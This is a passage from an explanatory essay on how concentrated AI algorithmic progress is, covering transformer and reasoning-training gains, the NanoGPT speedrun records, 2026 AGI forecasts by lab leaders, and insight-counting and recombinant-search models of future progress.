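so each equal multiple of compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion. With the exponent that Hoffmann's team measured, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, whether the rate starts at 4 percent or at 1 percent.

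The table supports Yudkowsky's picture more than Hanson's. If two of the eight or so ideas account for 88 percent of the gain, the Pareto tail index would be about 1.1, which implies a more unequal distribution than the 80/20 rule. But eight ideas are far too few to establish an index, and these were mostly well-known ideas that someone had thought worth testing. A long tail of obscure improvements could explain some of the remaining 6.5-fold difference between 3,360 and 22,000. Even if small ideas produced that whole difference, the transformer would still account for 59 percent of the total gain. The difference may also be smaller than it seems. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that Ho's estimate may be around ten times too high, because later models tended to have both better algorithms and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

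The result depends more on how we count the transformer. If we divide its share equally among attention, residual connections and normalization, each gets 24 percent, still more than anything else in the table. If we divide it among a dozen design choices, each gets 6 percent and progress looks much more evenly spread. The 352-fold figure is for the whole combination, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't try to divide it.

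### How much of the gain belongs to compute

A transformer helps far more with a large compute budget than with a small one, so its share of progress depends partly on hardware. Compute budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the effect of this growth on a few old ideas may explain much of what looks like a steady flow of new ones.

In their example, a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute but no new ideas. Compared with a standard transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, each model has the same twofold efficiency gain, so the developer has made no algorithmic progress since the first one. Compared with an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63 percent a year, because an LSTM would use compute less and less efficiently as the budget grew. After six years, this apparent gain has grown nearly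 19-fold, still with no new ideas. A measured rate of progress therefore means little unless the reference model is known, and a fast rate measured against an old model does not show that current models will improve further.

This also bears on the thought experiment about sending either modern chips or modern research papers back to 2008. With only 10^16 operations available, the ideas the team counted reduce the compute needed about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. On a log scale, 20-fold is 37 percent of the 3,360-fold gain, so nearly two-thirds of the gain requires both the papers and the bigger machines. This matters for whether AI could improve itself on a fixed stock of chips.

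This partly supports Hanson's argument about cheap computing, but the method still mattered. A developer who kept using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to get the same result. Small fixes to LSTMs had not closed that gap, and many variants had brought little benefit.

Scale dependence also makes large insights harder to recognize. An idea that cuts compute requirements 300-fold at large scale may cut them only a few-fold in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse. Researchers with little compute may try the idea and abandon it.

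### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest transformer in these experiments. Because the curves cover so many orders of magnitude, a small error in either slope would change the result a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, their two large steps still accounted for most of the gain. That is somewhat reassuring, but Kaplan's recipe went wrong partly because his team had studied small models.

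The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Engineers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, but there is very little research on scaling up LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. Similarly, researchers long believed that SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings.

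Data is a more serious omission, because the team ran no experiments on it. One group reported a 10-fold gain from a single carefully filtered dataset, though most earlier web datasets were within about 3-fold of each other. Patel and Han, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argued in September 2026 that data now accounts for most of the progress in pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Data work tends to consist of many decisions about which text to keep, clean or rewrite, so including it would probably make progress look less concentrated. But a single good way of selecting text could also be a large insight.

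The measurements also leave out what developers do after pre-training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. They miss useful changes that don't reduce the number of operations, such as FlashAttention, which makes transformers run faster by moving data around the chip more efficiently.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed public record of small improvements is Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), a code repository that hosts a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips and try to reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of text, and they must repeat their runs enough times to show that the result wasn't luck. The starting point, a program by Andrej Karpathy and others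 that reproduces the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, took 45 minutes in May 2024.

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the contest's history up to March 2026 and rated how deep each idea was. By then 36 people had contributed to 77 records, counting Karpathy's, and had cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as a library upgrade or a new schedule for the batch size, gave a 21-fold speed-up, or 89 percent of the total on a log scale.

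The depth of an idea didn't predict its effect very well. METR counts the Muon optimizer as a breakthrough, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. Muon cut the speedrun's time by about a fifth. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, cut the time by 30 percent, even though the library's developers had done the difficult work and the contestant mainly had to move the code over.

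So far, the contest fits Hanson's description of innovation quite well. No single record accounted for more than about 11 percent of the speed-up on a log scale. But the five largest of the 76 improvements produced 47 percent of the total, compared with about 26 percent under a tail index of 2. Part of this concentration arose because contestants often submitted several changes at once.

The contest also had features that would make each idea's contribution look small. It started from a transformer, so it left out the largest item in the table above. It kept the target fixed, so an idea that helps only larger models would show little or no benefit. Many of the ideas were already in the literature. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or libraries, 3.0-fold to techniques they adapted, and 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. The contest therefore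 partly measures how fast people can collect known improvements, which may be steadier than the rate of discovery.

### One step worth 30 percent

From January 2025 until the record reached 67.6 seconds, contestants made more than seventy improvements in a row, none of which cut the time by more than about 8 percent. Together they made training about three times faster. The next two records made it another ten times faster. The first cut the time to 39.9 seconds, and the second, which Brunborg (2026) described that October in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut it to 6.7 seconds.

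Brunborg's method builds a table of which tokens follow each n-gram, or sequence of n tokens, in the training data. It does this on the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100s did the training. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The table covers 37 billion tokens, while the fastest run of early 2025 trained on just 0.73 billion, so the model can look up passages that it never had time to learn. On rare passages in the validation text, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, a model without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while Brunborg's has a loss below 0.2. But most of the benefit comes from more ordinary text, such as stock phrases and advertisements.

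The whole speed-up since May 2024 is now about 403-fold. These are the shares of the five largest steps on a log scale:

| Record | Time before and after | Speed-up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram hints | 39.9 s to 6.7 s | 5.95 | 30% |
| Bundle including an n-gram table, a new optimizer and 8-bit arithmetic | 67.6 s to 39.9 s | 1.69 | 9% |
| Bundle of four changes to the network | 22.3 min to 15.2 min | 1.47 | 6% |
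| Tuned learning rate and new position encoding | 45 min to 31.4 min | 1.43 | 6% |
| FlexAttention | 7.2 min to 5.0 min | 1.43 | 6% |
| Nearly 90 others together | | 13.3 | 43% |

In plain time, n-gram hints saved only 33 seconds, while the very first improvement had saved more than 13 minutes.

The new step is not quite comparable with the gains Gundlach and colleagues measured. Part of it comes from using idle processors and consulting far more text, so it doesn't show how much calculation the idea saves. This is less of a problem for earlier records. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI coding tools to estimate how many operations each record run took, and the estimates fell roughly in line with the record times. N-gram hints may also matter less for very large models, which can memorize much more on their own.

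The gains from other speedrun methods have partly carried over to larger models. Jordan reports that the October 2024 version, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2, and that Karpathy's program cost 2.5 times as much to reach that level. At the contest's smaller scale, the speed-up at that date was 3.4- to 3.8-fold.

Even with these reservations, the episode is a reason for caution about records of steady progress. Anyone who studied the contest in the spring of 2026 would have had good reason to think that no single idea could dominate it. Half a year later, one idea accounted for nearly a third of the contestants' total progress. A low tail index would produce this kind of surprise. Brunborg's advance also needed no new science. It was largely a recombination, since n-gram tables are decades older than transformers and the preceding record had already used one in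 a different way.

### Estimates for the newest models

Progress toward a fixed, modest target has been slower than progress at the frontier. Between 2019 and the spring of 2026, the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, according to two analyses that METR cites. The cost in dollars fell faster because hardware also improved. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training a model at GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a fall of about 2.5-fold a year.

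In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and a different set of colleagues estimated a much higher rate for AI models in general, with algorithmic efficiency improving about sixfold a year. As Fogelson and colleagues describe the method, they combined scores on many benchmarks into a single index of capability. They assumed that each score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability grows, and inferred capability from the scores. The index rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute.

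The two rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Validation loss measures only how well a model predicts text, while benchmark scores also reflect better data and what developers do after pre-training. Larger models also gain more from ideas whose value grows with compute. A sixfold yearly gain therefore doesn't mean that researchers are finding ideas several times as fast as the speedrun's history suggests.

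Jared Kaplan, author of the 2020 scaling recipe and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Such overestimates lead outsiders to credit compute with gains that came from ideas. This is a serious problem for the view that compute explains nearly all progress, at least in the last few years. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find and test ideas.

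Even if progress depends mostly on ideas, it could come from a few of them or from many. The best clue from a laboratory is a passage, apparently from Anthropic, that Willison quoted in November 2026. It describes the company's discoveries as "compute multipliers" that "stack", each new one making the earlier ones more valuable. This suggests many improvements, as Hanson would expect. It also seems to conflict with the experiments described above, in which the combined gain was much smaller than the product of the individual gains. Both could be right, since a company can choose methods that work well together, while the published components often did similar jobs. Without the company's measurements, outsiders can't tell how many improvements there are or whether two or three account for most of the gains.

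### Reasoning training as a possible third step

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues stops in 2023, just before an obvious candidate for another large step. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The training rewards attempts that reach the right answer, and models learn to try several approaches and correct their mistakes.

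Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If we multiply the 3,360-fold total by this gain, reasoning training would account for 22 percent of the new total on a log scale. The transformer's share would fall to 56 percent and Chinchilla scaling's to 13 percent, so these three steps would make up 91 percent of the total.

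That calculation favors reasoning training in one way, because compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute. These models also use much more compute to run, since they generate a long chain of reasoning for every question. The gain also varies widely between subjects and is greatest where answers are easy to check, so a single average is a poor guide to any one subject. But developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so an estimate from 2025 may be too low for current models if the gain grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

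It is debatable whether reasoning models came from one insight, as it is for the transformer. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps. The advance was mainly in getting the two to work together on a large scale, and several other laboratories soon had their own reasoning models. A tenfold gain is also less exceptional if algorithms improve sixfold a year, since it then equals about fifteen months of ordinary progress.

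## How many insights remain before AGI?

Two or three ideas account for most of the measured gain in language models' training efficiency, but that doesn't show how many more ideas AGI requires. In 2026, prominent figures in the field gave answers ranging from no new ideas to an entirely new approach.

### What leading figures said in 2026

Demis Hassabis gave the most specific number. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a January interview at Davos, he said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs". He expected them in areas such as continual learning (learning that goes on after training ends), memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. He said scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but leaned toward thinking it wouldn't be. By AGI he meant a system with physical skill and all the cognitive abilities humans have, including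 Einstein's ability to invent general relativity. He thought such a system was five to ten years away.

By October, Hassabis was saying AGI was two to three years away. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by AGI he still meant the full range of human cognition. Hassabis has proposed testing for it by training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

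Taken literally, the two forecasts moved AGI from the early or middle 2030s to about 2029 in nine months. The real change may have been smaller. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at another Davos event that same week, Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance of AGI within the decade. It's also unclear what changed his mind. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, an article on the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), traces the October forecast partly to progress at his drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, but drug discovery was not one of the gaps he had listed in January.

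Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks AGI will still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but doesn't think it needs a big one, according to remarks reproduced in techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. A few days earlier, in an interview for Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026), he had said that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close, a statement he then called "spiritual". He was not using a firm definition of AGI. Shortly before the interview, he had said that OpenAI "never defined" it and proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reports.

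No insights remain if Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is right. When the company released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Critics told the Australian magazine Information Age that they doubted it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge the claim against. Brockman had pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems. The foundation that runs the test called the result meaningful progress but didn't claim that Astra was AGI.

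Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, holds the opposite view. Kahn reports him saying in January that language models will never reach human-level intelligence and that the field needs a completely different approach. He wants systems that learn a "world model" from video so they can predict the consequences of their actions and plan. The model would predict what happens to objects and concepts, not the value of every pixel. He cited the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence that current systems can't deal with the physical world.

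Many researchers have shared at least part of this doubt. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That result is now old for this field, and respondents weren't asked how many new ideas would be enough.

### How definitions change the number

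Much of this disagreement is about how to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard without inventing a theory of physics or controlling a body, so Brockman could be right under the charter's definition even if Hassabis is right that AGI as he defines it still needs a breakthrough.

Forecasts have the same problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. The site's definition of AGI includes general robotic abilities, which may take longer to develop than AI that can do remote office work. But it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, which are central to Hassabis's standard for AGI.

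The count also depends on how large an advance must be to qualify as a "breakthrough." Hassabis named at least four gaps but only one or two breakthroughs, so he presumably thinks that one idea could close several gaps, or that scaling will close some of them. He and Altman might be describing the same future research. If the remaining progress amounts to a 100-fold gain in efficiency, it could come from two tenfold steps, which sounds like Hassabis's forecast, or from about seven doublings, which sounds like Altman's.

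Commercial interests may also bias these statements. Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. LeCun has founded a company to build world models, and Hassabis says his own laboratory has an advantage because it has enough researchers to pursue both scaling and new ideas.

### The Median Group's insights model

The Median Group, a small research organization, tried to replace such guesses with a calculation. For its model, the group assumed that AI advances through insights that let a system do more with the same resources, and that more computing power alone won't be enough. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, summarized the model in a review of AI forecasts whose figures date from about 2022.

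To estimate the rate of discovery, the Median Group first listed past discoveries it judged at least as significant as the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor in language modeling. It then fitted a straight line to the cumulative count since 1945, so the model assumes that insights keep arriving at a constant rate.

The second ingredient is a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes, before seeing further evidence, about the fraction of the necessary insights already found. Users can enter their own beliefs or choose a Pareto distribution, the power law introduced earlier. The straight line then gives the date when the count will reach any given total, and the prior gives the probability that this total is enough.

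In Epoch's table, the insights model's probability of AGI, or of AI with a comparably large effect on the world, is 4 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100. The median date is after the year 3000. When Epoch's staff divided their trust among five models, they gave the insights model 3 percent.

### A worked example

A simplified version shows where a median so far away comes from. Let n be the number of insights already known and N the total that AGI needs. Suppose our prior for N is a Pareto distribution with index 1, so that the chance that N exceeds x is proportional to 1/x. We also know that N is greater than n, because the insights we have are not yet enough. The chance that AGI needs more than k times as many as we have is then

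P(N > kn | N > n) = (1/kn) / (1/n) = 1/k.

This chance is one half when k is 2, so the median total is 2n, and our best guess is that we are halfway. The prior is called scale-free because this holds whether n is 10 or 1,000.

Suppose researchers have found 40 insights in the 70 years since 1956, when the field got its name. The median forecast is then 40 more. At a constant rate, finding them would take another 70 years, until 2096, and the chance of finishing within ten years is 10/(70 + 10), or 12.5 percent. If cumulative discoveries instead double every ten years, the total reaches 80 in 2036, and the median wait is ten years regardless of how long the field has existed. This prior gives Hassabis's two to three years only if the number of known insights doubles that often.

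The index matters even more than the rate. With an index of 1/4, the chance that N exceeds kn is k^(−1/4), which doesn't fall to one half until k is 16. These are the median waits in the example:

| | Index 1 | Index 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of discovery | 70 years | 1,050 years |
| Cumulative discoveries double every ten years | 10 years | 40 years |

An index of 1/4 nearly reproduces the Median Group's output. If we count from 1945, assume a constant rate and make the forecast in 2020, it gives AGI a 3 percent chance by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 17 percent by 2100, with a median around the year 3145. This shows how a prior of this shape can push the median past the year 3000 whatever is on the list of insights, though it doesn't prove that the Median Group used this index.

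The same mathematics can test Hassabis's claim that only "one or two" insights remain. With an index of 1, the chance that at most two more are needed is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number already known. That is about 5 percent if we know 40 insights, but 40 percent if we count only the very largest ideas and find three. His claim is therefore much more plausible for breakthroughs as large as the transformer than for insights in general.

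The prior includes no evidence about what current systems can do. Someone with good reason to think that AI is close to AGI, or that it is missing something basic, should adjust these numbers.

### Counting years instead of insights

Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model avoids having to decide what counts as an insight. As Epoch explains, it treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. A trial might be a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work or a certain amount of computing. The model estimates how likely the next trials are to succeed.

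Davidson's method generalizes a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under Laplace's rule, after T failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next s trials is s/(T + s + 1). Davidson wanted to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036, given that nobody had built it by 2020. If each calendar year after 1956 is a trial, T is 64 and s is 16, so the rule gives 16/81, or about 20 percent. The scale-free prior with a constant rate of discovery gives 16/80, so counting insights that arrive at a steady rate produces almost the same forecast as counting years.

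Laplace's rule also implies that the first year of research had a 50 percent chance of success, which is far too high. Davidson therefore chose a lower chance, p, for the first trial. The formula then becomes

s / (1/p + T + s − 1).

If p is 1/300, for example, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20 percent to about 4 percent. The choice of p matters so much because 64 years of failure are weak evidence against a chance that was already low.

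Epoch reports Davidson's combined probabilities of AGI as 6 percent by 2030, 11 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2100. Counting researchers or compute instead of years can raise the near-term probability, because both have grown so fast that a recent year contains far more trials than a year in the 1960s. Epoch's staff gave this model 28 percent of their trust. But as with the insights model, its estimate would be the same whether AI systems had barely improved since 1956 or were one step from AGI.

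### Can anyone know that AGI is two insights away?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written exchange from 2025, Tsvi argued that nobody has the evidence to be confident that AGI is near. Tsvi, who is concerned with reducing the risk of human extinction, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 1 percent or less. Abram, the other participant, put it at 50 percent at one point and 60 percent at another. Abram meant a system that can do almost anything better than humans, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI.

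Tsvi argued that general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas. A computer doesn't contain them by default, just as a pile of steel isn't already a bridge. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested whole organisms over whole lifetimes. AI developers mostly get feedback on short tasks and small training runs, so they may miss ideas that matter only over longer periods. Tsvi concluded that without strong evidence that we already have most of the ideas, we should spread our forecasts for AGI's arrival over a wide range of dates.

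Abram replied that the ideas may not be so deep. OpenAI had changed its methods substantially twice, first by training chatbots on human feedback in 2022 and then by training reasoning models in 2024. At that pace, Abram expected one or two more such shifts before AI became a major help in research. Those shifts would only have to enable AI systems to take over much of the search for the remaining ideas AGI needs. Abram also thought that AI research had long been slow at turning ideas into working programs. If AI could do 30 years of graduate students' programming in a few weeks, researchers could try combinations of ideas that nobody had had time to build.

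Tsvi doubted that the missing ideas would come much faster with more free time, because they were the kind you "usually get 0 of in your life, 1 if you're lucky". Rapid progress on benchmarks didn't change this view. Tsvi compared that progress to adding horses to a carriage, which makes it more powerful but will never let it pull a skyscraper. Vehicles kept getting more powerful only because people invented other technologies.

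By the end Abram had come down to about 30 percent. Tsvi had found a real gap in the argument, since the rate at which laboratories produce new training methods doesn't show how many they need. But wide uncertainty doesn't justify 1 percent either. In mid-2025, the scale-free prior with index 1 would have given about a 7 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at a constant rate of discovery, and about 32 percent if discoveries doubled every ten years. With an index of 1/4, the figures are 2 and 9 percent. Abram's final number is therefore within the range an uninformed forecaster might choose, and Tsvi's is slightly below it.

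A commenter then thought it reasonable to ask how likely it was that AI was "merely two insights from AGI, as opposed to one or many". They suggested that one missing piece was the ability to imagine scenes in three dimensions, which models might learn from video. Tsvi replied, "I deny this", and had no idea how anyone could estimate this likelihood. In Tsvi's view, this kind of human imagination grows out of something more general, so adding a special module for it would miss the important idea.

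Another commenter argued that AI mainly lacked long-term memory and continual learning, two of the gaps Hassabis named the following January. Tsvi objected to all claims of the form "we just need X". Naming an ability is much easier than knowing how to produce it. "Continual learning" could mean a modest change to training, or a dozen discoveries about what to remember, when to revise it and how to keep new lessons from damaging old ones.

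This is a strong objection to counting insights by listing gaps, but it doesn't show that the number of insights is large, because one discovery could also close several gaps. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from about the same time, is more candid about the uncertainty. Its author considers memory, continuous learning, judgment and insight as possible missing pieces, finds each debatable, and admits to not knowing what is missing.

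Some of the exchange's evidence is already out of date. Abram had found that models made basic errors when asked to prove new theorems, but Axios reports that by September 2026 Astra had helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers. Tsvi had set a different standard in advance, which was whether AI would invent many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. When a commenter later pointed to AI solutions of open problems, Tsvi said they were hard to evaluate and had changed little.

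### Lists made in hindsight

Any model based on past insights depends on who makes the list, since no one agrees on how large an insight has to be. But not every bias in the list affects the forecast. If a stricter judge removed half the entries from every period, n and the rate of discovery would both fall by half, so the median wait under a scale-free prior would stay the same.

A bias toward particular periods is a more serious problem. The importance of a recent idea may not be clear yet, especially if its benefits appear only at large scale, as the transformer's did. Suppose researchers made 2, 4, 8 and 16 important discoveries in four successive decades, but people have so far recognized only half of the last group. The list would then show 2, 4, 8 and 8, as though discovery had leveled off, and a straight line fitted to it would understate the pace. Epoch also questions the assumption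 of a constant rate. Discovery could speed up as investment grows, or slow down if researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

Hindsight also affects which ideas seem relevant. A list made today would probably favor those that led to language models. If LeCun is right, some of those don't count toward AGI, and we have made less progress than the list would suggest. Conversely, an idea that now looks like a dead end might turn out to be important when combined with another.

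Forecasts that only a few insights remain are hard to check, even in hindsight. A forecaster who said in 2010 that AGI was two key insights away, and who now says it is one away, could have been right both times if the transformer was one of the two. The same forecaster could also keep saying for decades that one insight remains.

### Can compute replace the missing insights?

The most serious objection to the insights model is that it leaves out compute. Other forecasters have based their forecasts mainly on compute, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews their mixed record. In 1988 Hans Moravec forecast AGI for 2010, then moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each forecast it for the late 2020s, which is close to what Hassabis now expects.

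Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is the most detailed forecast of this kind. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and converted expected improvements in algorithms into equivalent increases in compute, so the forecast doesn't depend on the number of insights. Epoch lists the model's median date as 2052, roughly a thousand years earlier than the insights model's. Epoch's staff gave the biological anchors model half of their trust.

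Compute can replace some insights. Hassabis wants models to store only what is important, as the brain does. Without a method for that, developers can give a model a longer context window and let it keep nearly everything, which takes more compute. But a longer window may never do all that continual learning does, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

Even Abram, who expected a lot from scaling, thought it wouldn't be enough. Abram estimated that the compute used for the largest training runs would grow 568-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2030. Abram put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 30 percent, but would have put it at no more than 10 percent if only compute changed, so most of the estimate depended on new ideas. Abram also expected compute growth to slow sharply by about 2030, when developers would run out of money for runs ten times larger than the last.

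Cotra's own range shows how much depends on the ideas that go with the compute. At the low end, matching the computation in a human brain over one lifetime takes about 10^24 operations. Developers passed that figure several years ago, but few people called the results AGI. At the high end, matching all the computation that evolution performed takes up to 10^52 operations, which is at least 10^26 times as much as Anthropic used to train most of its 2026 models. Even if training compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year, reaching that level would take more than 40 years. Evolution produced intelligence without anyone understanding it, but its search took an enormous amount of computation. A search that starts from what people already know might need far less.

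## When can simple search find useful combinations?

Simple search is a loop that proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if the result improves. Running the loop doesn't require understanding why a change helps, so a person, a program or natural selection can do it. If simple search can find what AI still lacks, the number of missing insights matters less than the number of tests developers can run.

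Some of the largest advances so far, including the transformer and n-gram hints, were mainly recombinations of existing ideas. A search could test every combination of known ideas and keep the best, but the number of combinations grows quickly. There are 100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6 = 161,700 ways to choose three ideas from 100, and about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. If each test takes one machine an hour, a thousand machines would need about a week to test every set of three from 100 ideas, and about 19 years from 1,000. Choosing four ideas from 1,000 raises the number of combinations to about 41 billion.

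### Partial credit

Whether a search is practical depends mainly on partial credit, meaning that a partly right combination scores better than a wrong one. Suppose a design has ten components with 20 options each, and one option is best for each component. If each best option helps on its own, the searcher can try all 20 options for one component while holding the others fixed, keep the best, and move on to the next component. That takes 10 × 20 = 200 tests. If only the full set of best options works, all other combinations look equally bad, and the searcher may have to try all 20^10 combinations, or about 10^13. At one test a second, the first search takes a little over three minutes and the second could take more than 300,000 years.

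Many real designs are somewhere in between, with components that depend on a few others:

| How the ten components depend on each other | Tests needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Each helps on its own | 200 |
| Five pairs, each useful only when both parts are right | 2,000 |
| Two groups of five, each useful only when all five are right | 6.4 million |
| Useful only when all ten are right | 10 trillion |

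McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, studied this middle ground with a model in which each component of a technology interacts with a cluster of others. Changing one component redraws the costs of its whole cluster at random, and the change stays only if the cluster's total cost falls. In a cluster of d components, the chance of beating the current total is roughly proportional to that total raised to the power d. Halving the cost therefore makes the next improvement 2^d times as rare, or twice as rare for a single component and 32 times as rare for a cluster of five. Trial and error keeps working in this model, but it slows down much sooner when each component interacts with many others.

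Partial credit can also lead a search to a dead end. Two changes might each make a network 2 percent worse alone but 10 percent better together. A loop that accepts only improvements would reject both. It has reached a local optimum, a design that no single change can improve even though a better design exists. The searcher can escape by testing changes in pairs, sometimes accepting a loss, or starting again from a different design, but all of these take more tests. In the example with ten components, 190 designs differ from the current one in a single component, and 16,245 differ in two.

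Noise increases the number of runs a search needs, because training the same network twice gives slightly different results. If the difference between two designs is as large as the typical variation between runs, detecting it with reasonable confidence takes about eight runs of each design. If the difference is a tenth as large, it takes about 800. Noise also produces false positives. If one useless idea in a thousand passes a test by chance, about 160 of the 161,700 triples would pass even if none of them worked. Developers can save money by testing on small models, but then they may miss ideas that help only at large scale.

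### How ideas become ingredients

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which Hanson cited in the 2008 debate, is the best-known economics paper on what happens when each successful combination becomes an ingredient for new ones. Its main conclusion is that our ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than our ability to think of them does.

A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred produces a useful new idea, testing them all brings the total to about 150 ideas. Testing the new pairs this makes possible brings the total to 212, and further rounds bring it to 324 and then 624, with growth accelerating each time. But if researchers can test only 1,000 pairs in each round, they gain just ten ideas a round, however many pairs remain untested. An AI system that proposed ideas without making them easier to test would therefore help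 much less than the number of ideas it proposed would suggest.

More combinations help only if some of them are better than what we already have. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each combination as a random draw from a probability distribution. The economist Samuel Kortum had earlier argued that steady growth requires the heavy tail of a Pareto distribution. Jones found that a much thinner tail is enough, because the number of combinations grows so fast. If a recipe can include or omit each of n ingredients, there are 2^n recipes. With an exponential distribution, the best of K draws grows roughly as the logarithm of K, so the best of 2^n recipes improves in proportion to n. If the number of ingredients grows at a steady percentage rate, so does the quality of the best recipe.

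The same mathematics is less encouraging for someone who has to test the recipes. With an exponential distribution, the best of 161,700 draws is about 12.6 times the average, and the best of 166 million is about 19.5 times the average. A thousand times as many tests improves the best result by only 55 percent. With a Pareto distribution whose tail index is 2, the same increase in testing would make the best result about 32 times better. Brute-force testing therefore helps far more in a lumpy field, where a few recipes are far better than the rest.

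But both calculations assume that the searcher tests every recipe, and 100 ingredients can form about 10^30 of them. Nobody could test that many, so the searcher needs some way to tell which recipes are promising.

### Growing an adder from one logic gate

In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) showed how a search can reach a complicated design without trying every possible design. Their program started with one kind of logic gate, NAND, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. At each step it wired together up to 12 existing circuits at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as comparing or adding numbers. If a circuit came closer to a listed function than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer components, the program added it to a library, and later steps could use it as a single part.

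The program was given a list of goals chosen for addition, and within 64,000 steps it built a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so random guessing would have had essentially no chance. The program succeeded because it kept partly correct circuits and built on them. On the way to a 2-bit adder, for example, it kept a circuit that got the lowest digit of the answer wrong and the other two right, then added parts to correct the error.

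Arthur and Polak also removed an intermediate goal, the full adder, from the program's list. A full adder adds two single bits and a carried bit, and larger adders use it repeatedly. Without this goal, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The search also often failed to find circuits for random functions, which have no repeating pattern that would let simpler circuits serve as parts.

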